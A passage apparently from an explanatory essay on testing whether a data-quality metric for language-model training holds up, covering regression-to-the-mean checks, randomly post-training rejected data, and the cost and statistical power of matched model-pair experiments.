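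A more informative test compares the selected models' behaviour with the original forecast. At a correlation of 0.8, individual outcomes scatter around the forecast with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the average error across five models has a standard error of 0.6/√5, or about 0.27. If the forecast gain was 1.5 but the five models gained only 0.5 on average, regression to the mean can't explain the shortfall. The developer should then look for an extremal or causal failure and stop using the metric for that kind of data until they find one.

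This test covers only data that scored well, so it misses good data that scored badly, such as the mix with 10% 4chan text. To find such data, the developer also has to put some of the rejected data through the full post-training recipe, choosing it at random as Schultzberg advises for product changes. The recipe should include any reinforcement learning planned for the product, since a ranking that holds after SFT may change after RL.

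Tice and colleagues estimate that each 6.9-billion-parameter model costs $35,000, so a matched pair trained from scratch costs $70,000 and five pairs cost $350,000. If the metric picked the better model in all five pairs, its true error rate could still be as high as 45%. Twenty correct picks out of twenty would lower that limit to 14%. Twenty pairs that differ only in a final training stage would cost about $17,000 with SFT and DPO, plus the cost of the documents and tests, but they would provide no evidence about data used earlier in training.
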